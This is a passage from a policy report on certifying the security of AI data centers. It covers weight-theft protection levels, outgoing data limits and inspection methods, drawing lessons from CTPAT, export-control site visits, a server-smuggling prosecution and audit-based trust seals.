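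Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls the software can't raise it. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Both sides could be right about different sites. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 8.6 gigabytes a day, or roughly 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) of plain text, which is plenty for researchers using a model inside a closed network. But suppose a site serves the public with 20,000 chips, each producing 500 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. It must send out 40 megabytes a second to deliver its answers, and at that speed 2 TB of model weights could leave in about 14 hours. The operator would have to rely on monitoring instead. If monitoring kept hidden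 data below 1 percent of the traffic, the theft would take about 58 days.

The limit also hinders training across several sites, because their chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, anything above the limit must travel between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible. The devices also give guards something new to watch for, since a 2 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail.

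Smaller secrets can still leak. Two billion tokens a day would give someone plenty of answers for imitating the model through distillation. The ideas behind a model are even smaller. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identify 44 ways to steal them and note that a thief may need only a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Much of this knowledge is in offices and in people's heads, where a data center certificate can't protect it.

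### A site built only to run models

The draft's isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, and in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a partial workaround, a design for a site that runs finished models but doesn't train them.

The design has three main elements. The first is strict partitioning, so that an attacker who breaks into one part of the system can't move freely to the others. Some of the links between parts are controlled by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, for example because one end of an optical cable has a transmitter but no receiver. If a diode lets data into a room, nothing can come back out through the same cable, whatever software the attacker installs.

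A site that answers questions needs a way to send the answers out, so the third element covers the rules for passing messages between the protected parts. RAND proposes formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. This is practical only for simple designs, which is one reason the site would have few features. The proof also can't cover dangers that the engineers left out of the specification.

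RAND says operators could now build such a site with proven technology, a big change from 2024. But the site would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so it would suit a defense agency or an emergency service better than a company with millions of customers and frequent updates. RAND is still recommending that work begin on detailed designs and prototypes, so certifiers have no finished example to compare other sites with.

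### What AI companies and the EU ask for now

No leading AI company appears to have publicly claimed to have reached SL4 or SL5. Anthropic's admission about its own defenses effectively rules out both levels for that company. The outside rating whose basis Anthropic disputes puts both Anthropic and OpenAI below SL3.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its most capable models, including early limits on outgoing data. This protection aimed to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic. That is fairly close to the goal of SL3.

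Other companies' commitments from that period were weaker. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, reviews the policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had at the time in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not protect against insiders or organized crime, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any particular level or measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have done more since then.

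Some developers may not fully meet even SL2, which allows weights only on servers. In *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies seem likely to automate much of their AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The task force considers SL5 most necessary once that research is automated, because a stolen model could then help a rival state develop successor models.

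The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Yoshua Bengio and other experts, sets out one way to comply. Each developer sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. This minimum corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3. Developers must also consider any other attackers they expect. For a frontier model these should include states, but the code leaves much of the judgment about which attackers to expect to the developers.

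The code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. CSET suggests that the code could influence what other countries expect of developers. But it applies to model developers, so it would affect data center operators mainly through their contracts with those developers.

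### Requirements that go out of date

Even a good standard needs regular updates, and CTPAT has a poor record of making them. GAO found that CBP set the program's minimum security requirements in 2001 and first updated them in 2020. Since 2006, the law has required CBP to review them at least once a year and make any necessary changes.

The 2020 update did not solve the problem. Officials told GAO that they had since reviewed the requirements for some types of business, but couldn't produce documents to show it. They had also worked with rail companies on new security risks, but had not changed the requirements for rail by June 2025. They explained that the program had no formal procedure for annual reviews. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, accepted GAO's recommendation to create one.

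A customs program may still work after such neglect because fences and container seals change slowly, but AI security changes much faster. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production use, and SL5 impossible. Two years later, it thought a limited SL5 site was ready to build. If a data center standard from 2026 went as long without an update as CTPAT's did, its first update would come in 2045.

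Attackers also improve, and Nevo expects AI to make less well-resourced attackers more capable. If a criminal gang can soon do what only a state agency could do in 2024, an SL3 site may no longer stop the gang. Its certificate would then overstate the site's protection, even though it still described the locks and software accurately.

A legal duty to review the standard isn't enough. A better rule might make the standard expire after two years unless the certifier publishes a new edition, and give existing certificate holders a fixed period to meet it. A certifier that did nothing would lose its ability to issue certificates, and operators would have a reason to complain. Frequent changes to requirements that affect the building would be expensive, so those might need a longer cycle than the rules on software.

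### Can any standard stop a top intelligence service?

Skeptics doubt that better standards would make much difference against the most capable states. Hackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite their heavy investment in security. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. A state may also spend millions of dollars finding a flaw in a common program, then use it against one more company at very little extra cost.

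An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. Better security that cut the chance per attempt to 1 percent would lower the total to about 10 percent. That is a big improvement, but it is hardly reliable protection for weights that could be used to cause catastrophic harm.

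Supporters of a standard reply that it still helps to slow attackers down and make them use more resources. A state that needs eight months to copy a model gets an older model and risks discovery throughout. RAND's distinction between SL4 and SL5 also supports their case. The leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at top priority. A site that stops the standard operations forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations or choose another target.

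This is a good argument for most models. It is weaker for the most valuable ones, because a model that could automate AI research is the kind of target that a state would launch a top-priority operation against. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools for SL5 now, even if companies don't use them all immediately. Nevo proposes starting with small government pilot sites that only run models, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, because Nevo doubts that companies would build them without government support.

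A certifier could write a usable SL3 standard fairly soon, without waiting for those facilities, by taking SP 800-53, adding rules for checkpoints and management networks, and setting fixed numbers where it leaves blanks. Experts mostly agree on what belongs at that level, and according to the available accounts, meeting it would improve security for at least some leading developers. An SL4 standard would take longer because experts still disagree about basic measures such as the limit on outgoing data. For SL5, the certifier would need government help with vetting and equipment.

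The certificate should name the security level and the edition of the standard, such as "SL3, 2027", instead of just calling the operator trusted. Otherwise a government might see that a site had passed and let it host a model that the site wasn't built to protect. If the certificate named the level, a developer whose model needed protection from China's best hackers would know that an SL3 site wasn't enough.

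## How closely would inspectors look?

A certificate marked "SL3, 2027" shows a model developer which standard a site should meet, but not how the certifier checked. One certifier could issue it after sending a questionnaire, and another after hiring professional hackers to spend three months trying to break in. The customs program CTPAT has relied on short visits arranged in advance, and US export officials have sometimes approved foreign companies without visiting them.

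### Six ways to check an operator

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-description:** the operator answers the certifier's questions | Operators that don't know the rules or admit to a gap | Lies, and mistakes the operator hasn't noticed |
| **Document review:** the certifier reads policies, logs, contracts and staff records | Missing procedures, and records that contradict each other | Forged records, and staff who ignore the written rules |
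| **Announced visit:** inspectors come on an agreed date | Missing fences, cameras or chips, and staff who can't explain their own procedures | Anything the operator can stage or hide before the date |
| **Surprise visit:** inspectors come without notice | How the site runs on an ordinary day, such as whether anyone escorts contractors | Software flaws, stolen passwords and hackers already in the network |
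| **Simulated attack:** hired experts try to break in | Ways in that nobody had thought of | Routes the testers can't or may not try, and flaws that appear after the test |
| **Continuous monitoring:** the site sends the certifier a constant stream of data | Changes between visits, and a theft in progress | Whatever the sensors don't cover, and false data from a dishonest operator |

A certifier can't rely on the most expensive check alone, because each check finds different problems. Nobody can tell by looking at a server who is renting it, so contracts and company registers are still the best way to find a customer's hidden Chinese parent company. Visits are good for counting chips, but the certifier needs simulated attacks and monitoring to find out whether a spy could copy the weights.

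The American schemes mostly use the cheaper checks. The bills on trusted United States persons and the November 2026 exemption for American companies could both rely on self-description. Even the stricter VEU program of October 2024 relies mainly on document review before the first chips arrive.

Even simulated attacks are much better at finding security holes than at showing that there are none. If each attempt to reach the weights had a 25 percent chance of success, a team making ten separate attempts would still fail every time in about 6 percent of cases. To be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 5 percent per attempt, the certifier would need 59 failures in a row, all by teams as good as the attackers it feared. A real spy might also bribe or threaten the staff, which the testers can't do.

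### What CTPAT's inspectors have checked

According to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), CBP at first granted CTPAT benefits as soon as a company sent in its signed agreement, without reading the company's description of its security. In February 2004 it started reading the descriptions and checking importers' customs records before granting benefits. But it still didn't wait for validation, its check of a company's actual practices.

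By November 2004, CBP had certified about 4,200 companies but validated 409 of them, or about 10 percent. It had hired only 40 specialists by that August, and it had given up its original goal of validating every member within three years.

The validations were also weak. CBP and the company agreed on which practices to examine and which sites to visit. CBP had no minimum standard for what counted as a validation, and it discouraged its specialists from using a checklist because it didn't want to appear to be conducting an audit. CBP replied to GAO that CTPAT was a voluntary partnership, not a program to confirm compliance with regulations, and was only one of several layers of security. That defense is reasonable for cargo, but not for a data center operator whose certificate replaces the license check on its chips.

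CBP then fixed much of the coverage problem. By September 2007 it had 156 specialists, and by the end of that year it had validated 79 percent of certified members. Importers also had to pass validation before receiving the larger benefits.

GAO found in 2008 that the depth of the checks had improved much less. CBP's procedure was to give a company 30 days' notice, an outline of the topics and a list of documents to have ready. The visit lasted 4 to 12 hours. A specialist listened to the company explain its practices, asked questions, looked at evidence and toured the site.

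Specialists didn't directly test whether the security measures worked. CBP considered testing impractical because the program was voluntary, its resources were limited, and many of the suppliers were abroad and outside its jurisdiction. CBP could have made more use of companies' own audits, which its questionnaire asked about. But none of the 11 specialists GAO interviewed used the audit results in their assessments. Those 11 weren't a representative sample, but CBP's rules didn't require any specialist to use the results.

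The questionnaire ran from about 250 lines to more than 900, depending on the version. Every answer was "no" until the specialist changed it, so a reader couldn't tell whether a "no" meant that the company had failed, that the question didn't apply, or that the specialist had skipped it.

CBP also didn't systematically check whether companies fixed the faults it found. It gave GAO three validation reports with their cover letters as typical examples. In two of the letters, CBP told companies that they qualified for higher benefits while listing changes they still had to make to meet the minimum requirements. These changes included a system to detect abuse of the company's computers. When specialists returned about three years later, they didn't have to visit the places where they had found problems. At a data center, a thief could get in through an unfixed fault of this kind.

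A 2017 review found that technical faults in the program's computer system made it harder for CBP to carry out its validations, and that bad data kept it from knowing to what extent members were receiving their benefits. According to GAO, CBP has since implemented all of the review's recommendations.

By 2025 CTPAT had 157 staff and a budget of $40.5 million for almost 11,000 members, or about one employee for every 70 members and $3,700 per member. In 2007 it spent about $6,900 per certified company, so its budget per member has fallen by almost half, even before adjusting for inflation.

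The law requires CBP to validate a new member within a year where practicable, and to repeat the check at least every four years. Rechecking 11,000 companies every four years takes about 2,750 validations a year, or between 17 and 18 per employee. In 2007 CBP assumed that a specialist could do 20 a year, so the staff can probably keep up, but only if the visits stay short. CBP's 2025 work plan also allows virtual visits.

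CBP had no plan for the staff time needed to investigate security incidents, partly because officials didn't expect members to be involved in any, although hundreds were. CBP agreed at the time to address the weaknesses found in 2008, and some may be gone. The 2026 review wouldn't necessarily show this, because it focused on incidents and management rather than on what specialists do during a visit.

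### Getting into sites abroad

American inspectors usually need the host government's permission to enter a foreign site. BIS learned how much this mattered when it first offered VEU status to companies in China. It approved the first five in October 2007. Officials didn't visit any of them beforehand because they already knew the companies from their license applications.

The companies had to agree to inspections. But that same month, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control inquiries without its permission. A 2004 agreement between the United States and China on inspections didn't specifically cover the new program. BIS also had no procedures for the visits, and its officer in Beijing said in March 2008 that it was unclear how a review would work.

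GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the VEU program until Commerce had procedures for site reviews and an agreement with China that covered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) responded to such criticism that December, saying it could check sites in China and had recently done so under an existing arrangement. It said the lack of special procedures posed no security risk, but it was considering suspending the program because the dispute reduced its benefits for trade.

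The program nearly collapsed at the end of 2008, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. It recovered after China agreed to site visits in January 2009, and Commerce officials told GAO that reviews had begun. The agreement is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much notice BIS must give or what its inspectors may examine.

BIS's current capacity is small. According to the Export Controls Enforcement Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, 11 export control officers were stationed abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them. The bill also says that BIS's officers conducted more than 1,400 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. If 11 officers did them all, each did about 127, or one every two working days. That leaves little time to travel to a data center, let alone test its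 security.

Officers inspect less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). That may be enough, because most exports are much less sensitive than AI chips, but it means BIS has to choose well which items to inspect.

BIS wants more staff. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that the agency's fiscal 2026 budget request would have allowed it to station 30 officers abroad. The fiscal 2027 request seeks another 40, along with nearly 290 enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. Adding 40 officers to the 11 would cut the load to about 27 checks each, or roughly nine working days per check. But Congress has to provide the money, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About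 Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had not done any long-term workforce planning since 2016.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with sending servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final customer. The three were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

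Prosecutors say the group fooled inspectors with thousands of replica servers that didn't work. It allegedly set some up in a warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, after the real machines had gone to China. It showed some of the same replicas at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Beforehand, according to the Department of Justice, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas and their boxes.

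The group allegedly got around other checks too. When the manufacturer's compliance staff held shipments and started audits, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing enough data center space for all the servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes these allegations from the indictment.

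Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused men deceived it.

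A surprise visit might not have exposed the scheme, since the group already had its replicas by August. Switching on a server and requesting a signed attestation from its chips would have been more effective, because a replica can't produce one. If every server in the warehouse was fake, testing one would have been enough.

A more careful smuggler would mix real servers with fakes, so the inspector has to choose which ones to test. If 10 percent are fake, testing 30 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are fake, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would need to test about 300 to raise it to 95 percent. Testing that many would take a long day in a warehouse, but it should be easy in a running data center, where software can query every chip.

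Inspectors can also check electricity use. A site running 20,000 H100 chips at full load draws roughly 25 to 30 megawatts, including cooling. Meter readings would be harder to fake than a lease, because the operator would have to persuade a power company to confirm years of false readings. A certifier could be suspicious, too, of expensive AI chips that sit in a warehouse for months.

Cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas. If a certifier had been receiving that footage, it could have seen the deception before the inspector arrived.

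### A breach that audits didn't prevent

An honest operator can pass its audits and still fail to keep spies out. In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, whose department runs BIS. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, linked the hackers to China.

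Microsoft's cloud services for businesses had the usual security credentials, including SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certification and FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP requires penetration tests and regular scans as well as documents. Outside experts had therefore examined these services much more thoroughly than a CTPAT specialist examines an importer.

The hackers signed login tokens, the electronic passes that show a user has logged in, with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021 after the process caused an outage, so the old key still worked. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government agency accounts. When the board reported in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable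 and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

An auditor could have found the problem by asking for a list of every signing key and its age, but the key belonged to Microsoft's consumer system, which an audit of the company's business services could easily have left out. A data center certifier could make the same mistake by inspecting a building thoroughly but ignoring the developer's office network, where someone manages the keys that decrypt the weights.

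The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft and its auditors had missed, but only after the hackers had taken the emails. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that the department paid extra for. Model developers that rent space in a data center have at least as strong a reason to monitor access to their weights, and a certificate could require the operator to give them the logs to do so.

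This is one case, and nobody knows how many other intrusions Microsoft's audits prevented, but it shows that several respectable audits can miss the same simple fault.

### Standing access instead of visits

The European Union plans to offer some traders a "trust and check" status. These traders would give customs continuous access to their electronic records, so that officials could follow their goods as they moved. In return, they could release goods into the EU market without waiting for officials to act on each shipment, and pay duties later. In the European Commission's version, the new status would eventually replace the authorized economic operator status for customs simplifications.

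The Commission proposed this status in May 2023 as part of a larger customs reform. The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2024 and the member states agreed theirs in June 2025, allowing negotiations on a final text to begin. Under the Commission's timetable, importers outside online retail couldn't start using the necessary data system until 2032. As of 2026, the status therefore has no track record.

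The idea suits data centers because their equipment already produces most of the data a certifier would want. An operator could send daily location checks, software reports from its servers, door logs, and the total amount of data leaving each protected area.

The speed of such reports matters most for theft. If inspectors come every four years, a fault that appears at a random time goes unseen for two years on average. With monthly visits, the average is about two weeks. But at ten megabits per second, a thief can copy 2 terabytes of weights in 18.5 days, so an entire theft could easily happen between monthly visits, and only monitoring has a good chance of stopping it.

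Somebody would also have to read the alerts. If 200 sites each sent 50 a day, the certifier would have to sort through 10,000 daily, and most would be false alarms. An operator's security staff know the site and should deal with routine alerts, but the certifier would then need a way to find out if they were hiding serious ones. One option is to store all the raw logs at the site in a form that nobody can secretly alter, and let inspectors compare a random sample with what the operator reported.

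A spy could exploit the monitoring system itself. A central database describing the guards, networks and alarms of every frontier AI site would be a valuable target, and the theft of the commerce secretary's email shows that government systems are vulnerable. The certifier should therefore collect as little detail as it can, for example totals and signed test results instead of floor plans and network maps. At the most isolated sites, it may have to put inspectors inside the building and do without a live feed.

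### What a smaller number of sites makes possible

CTPAT's visits are shallow partly because it has so many members. A data center program would have far fewer. If it had CTPAT's 2025 staff and budget but only 200 sites, it could spend about $200,000 a year on each site, compared with $3,700 per CTPAT member. It would also have one employee for every 1.3 sites, compared with one for every 70 companies in CTPAT.

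The program could divide this effort unevenly. If 20 of the sites held frontier weights, it could station two inspectors permanently at each and still have 117 employees for the other 180 sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. A resident inspector sees the night shift, the repair crews and the shortcuts people take when they are busy, which an operator could hide during a short visit.

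Simulated attacks would also be affordable. Hiring six experts for three months, at $400,000 a year each, would cost $600,000. That is 0.1 percent of the $600 million price of the chips at a site with 20,000 of them. Testing all 20 frontier sites once a year would cost $12 million, less than a third of CTPAT's budget.

Finding qualified inspectors would be harder. In 2007 new CTPAT specialists got two weeks of initial training, which may be enough to inspect fences and container seals. Imitating a foreign intelligence service takes years of experience, and most people who have it already work for governments, security firms or the technology companies that the certifier would inspect. A data center is much more complicated than an importer's warehouse, and its software may change every week. The extra money per site would therefore buy less additional scrutiny than one would expect from the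 amount.

Funding also doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a data center abroad. For the American company's proposed site in Bahrain, BIS could state in its approval letter that inspectors may arrive without notice and test any server they choose. BIS would need Bahrain to agree to this in writing before the first chip shipped, because it would have much less to bargain with once the chips were there.

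## Do certified operators fail less often, and is that enough?

Inspections are worth their cost only if the operators that pass them later fail less often than others. No data center scheme has a track record that could show whether they do. CTPAT has such a record, and GAO published detailed figures on it in January 2026.

### CTPAT's incident figures

US customs recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Most were seizures of counterfeit goods, drugs, or prohibited items such as fireworks and live animals. About 2,200 of the incidents, or 1 percent, involved CTPAT members, although members account for over half of US imports by value. About 480 members, or 4 percent, had at least one incident, and a third of those had more than one.

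CTPAT members had 1 percent of the incidents and 51 percent of the imports. *Keeping the Chain Secure*, an article from Braumiller Consulting Group, which advises companies on CTPAT, concludes that this tiny share of incidents "proves the program works". The difference does look remarkable at first, since nonmembers had about 100 times as many incidents as members for each dollar of imports.

Much of this gap arises because customs included express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door and account for 81 percent of all incidents. They have little in common with a company that imports containers of furniture. Without express carriers, about 41,000 incidents remain. If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members accounted for about 5 percent of these.

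The log of members' incidents also left out a lot. It lists two intellectual property violations for the first four years and 374 for the fifth. Customs recorded about 76,500 counterfeit goods incidents in those first four years. So the 1 percent figure compares a log with almost no counterfeits to a total in which counterfeits were the largest category. Drugs allow a fairer comparison because the program logged them throughout. Members had 1.8 percent of the drug incidents, which is still low.

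Officials told GAO that around fiscal 2024 the program began logging small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl. Members' recorded incidents rose fourfold in a year, and those of member sea carriers rose even more. In fiscal 2023 the log linked member sea carriers to 37 incidents, out of 2,170 that customs recorded for all commercial sea carriers. A year later it linked them to 417 out of 2,351, which raised their share from under 2 percent to almost 18 percent. The carriers' security probably didn't get ten times worse in a year, so much of the increase likely comes from the broader logging.

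Other faults make the total too low or too high. The log covers only incidents that headquarters staff found, and omits those that field offices found or members reported. The program's acting director thought members seldom reported incidents, but CBP had no figures. But staff may also log every member connected with a shipment before deciding who was to blame, so a broker who only filed the paperwork can count the same as a smuggler. Some seizures may also appear more than once. In 39 percent of the records, nobody had written down what customs seized.

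CBP has since tightened its procedures, and by May 2026 GAO had closed all six of its recommendations as implemented. CBP now plans to check a random sample of incident records every quarter, including records from field offices and members. These changes should make future figures more reliable.

The 4 percent figure also combines kinds of members with very different incident rates. About 49 of some 3,300 importers, or 1.5 percent, had an incident. Air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of the membership, so there are at most about 110 of them, yet 65 had an incident. A carrier handles goods for many customers and can't know what each has packed. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of tenants is more like a carrier than an importer, so its regulator should expect a record closer to the carriers'.

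### Fewer inspections, fewer discoveries

Customs finds less contraband in cargo that it rarely inspects. According to *C-TPAT Benefits* (2015), a page from the trade association ICPA, importers in CTPAT's second tier were 3.5 times less likely than others to have a shipment selected for a security examination, and those in the third tier were nine times less likely. These ratios are uncertain because GAO found in 2017 that the data on members' benefits were unreliable.

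A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. Members and outsiders each send 100,000 shipments, and 1 percent of each group's shipments contain contraband. Customs opens a random 1 percent of the members' shipments and a random 4 percent of the outsiders', and finds any contraband in the shipments it opens.

| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments with contraband | 1,000 | 1,000 |
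| Shipments opened | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Cases found | 10 | 40 |
| Cases found per 100 inspections | 1 | 1 |

The outsiders seem four times worse, although both groups smuggle equally often. Only the last row reveals this.

The table below applies the same correction, roughly, to CTPAT. It shows how many times more incidents non-members had than members per dollar of imports, before and after adjusting for the two inspection ratios.

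| Incidents counted | Members' share | Gap before correction | Gap if customs inspects outsiders 3.5 times as often | Gap if customs inspects outsiders 9 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2020–2024 | 1% | 100 | 29 | 11 |
| Without express carriers, 2020–2024 | 5% | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Without express carriers, 2024 only | 8% | 11 | 3 | 1.3 |

These estimates are crude because they apply the ratios for importers to every kind of member and assume that express parcels make up little of the value of imports. The gaps in the last two rows should be larger if some of the members' incidents involved express parcels, and smaller if customs is good at picking out suspicious shipments from outsiders. Members probably have fewer incidents than outsiders, but the difference could be large or close to zero.

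A data center certifier could avoid this problem by choosing some certified and some uncertified sites at random, inspecting them equally thoroughly, and comparing the number of faults per inspection.

For theft of weights, the bias might even favor uncertified operators. A customs officer can find drugs that the importer knows nothing about, but the theft of a file often goes unnoticed unless the operator monitors its own network. Suppose certified operators suffer one theft per 100 sites each year and notice 80 percent of them, while uncertified operators suffer three and notice 20 percent. Certified operators would then report 0.8 thefts per 100 sites and uncertified operators 0.6, so the safer group would look worse. A certifier that punished operators for reporting thefts would also encourage them to monitor less carefully.

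### Do good firms join, or does joining improve firms?

Even a real difference in failure rates wouldn't prove that certification had caused it. Careful firms may simply be more likely to join.

Mexico's AEO program, which began certifying firms in 2012, mostly certified firms that customs already trusted. *Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) used customs records of irregularities in individual shipments. Firms that later obtained the certificate already had a better compliance record in 2009 to 2011, before they could have joined. About 97 percent of the certified firms had also belonged to an older Mexican scheme for trusted companies, which had no security requirements.

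Carballo and colleagues mainly studied exports. To separate the effect of the certificate from the quality of the firms, they compared changes in a firm's exports under the certificate with changes in its other exports in the same year. They also compared newly certified firms with firms about to be certified. Certification appeared to raise exports, partly because customs inspected the goods less often and released them faster, but this doesn't show that the goods were any safer.

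Research on CTPAT has a similar limitation. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Supply chain security certification and operational performance*, matched 101 certified importers listed on US stock exchanges with similar uncertified ones. The certified importers performed better as businesses. The researchers credit this to the signal the certificate sends to customers and officials, rather than to better processes at the firms. They also argue that firms with poor security have to spend more to qualify, so mostly above-average firms join.

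Studies of AEO programs elsewhere also measure trade. *VIP Pass to Markets* (Emlinger and Guimbard, 2024) examines the exports of French firms before and after certification, and *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia* (Irfan) estimates that certification raised imports by about 35 percent. None of these four studies tests whether joining a program makes a firm less likely to let contraband through.

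CBP hasn't answered this question either. GAO asked it in 2005 to develop measures of the program's results, and found in 2008 that it still had no measure of whether members' security had improved. In 2026 GAO pointed out that good measures might show no drop in incidents involving members, in which case CBP shouldn't be lowering their risk scores.

How much this matters depends on what the certificate is for. Suppose 60 careful operators each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and 40 careless ones each have a 5 percent chance. If only the careful ones join, certified operators will have one-fifth the failure rate of the others, but the industry will still average 2.6 failures a year, as before.

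This sorting is useful by itself against diversion, because inspectors can concentrate on the 40 careless operators. It could also help a model developer choose where to rent space. But a developer that already keeps its weights at certain sites, or owns its sites, gains nothing from learning that careful operators tend to apply. It needs the certification process to make those sites harder to break into.

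A certifier could test for such an effect by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing those already certified with those still waiting. But thefts would be too rare to use as the measure. To have a good chance of telling a 1 percent yearly failure rate from a 2 percent one, the certifier would need about 2,300 site-years of data from each group. With 100 sites in each, that would take 23 years. It could get an answer much sooner by running simulated attacks and comparing how often the testers got into each group's sites.

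### When the wrong firms want the badge

A certification that is easy to get may attract firms with something to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites that displayed privacy seals to reassure visitors.

Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site's sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on the company's advisory board.

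| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. In general, a seal is a good sign only if trustworthy firms are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

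P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The seal appeared on 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the first, reputable members gave the seal a good reputation, which later applicants could exploit. The same could happen to a data center certificate if it started with a few well-known cloud companies and then relaxed its checks as it grew.

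TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants didn't earn the seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Its standards also covered what sites did with personal information, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for things like spam and spyware. This is a fair objection to calling the members dishonest, since a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe in general. A certificate that just called an operator "trusted" would invite the same mistake.

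BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine's stricter review appears to have kept bad sites out, though three failures are too few to show that its members were better than average. The program was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

Edelman's results seem to contradict the argument by Tong and colleagues that good firms are the ones that join. Both can be right, because what a bad firm must spend to pass depends on how the certifier checks. If the certifier checks properly, a firm with poor security has to fix it first, and many won't bother. If the certifier accepts the firm's own description, a dishonest firm can pass by lying, which costs almost nothing, and may gain more from the badge than an honest one.

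Chip smugglers could gain far more than certification would cost them. Tong and colleagues cite an estimate that joining CTPAT initially costs an importer about $55,100. The company that allegedly posed as the final customer for Super Micro's servers bought $2.5 billion worth of them. A fee or extra fencing wouldn't deter such a buyer, so the certifier would have to rely on checks that are hard to fake, such as signed attestations from the chips.

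### How smugglers have used trusted status

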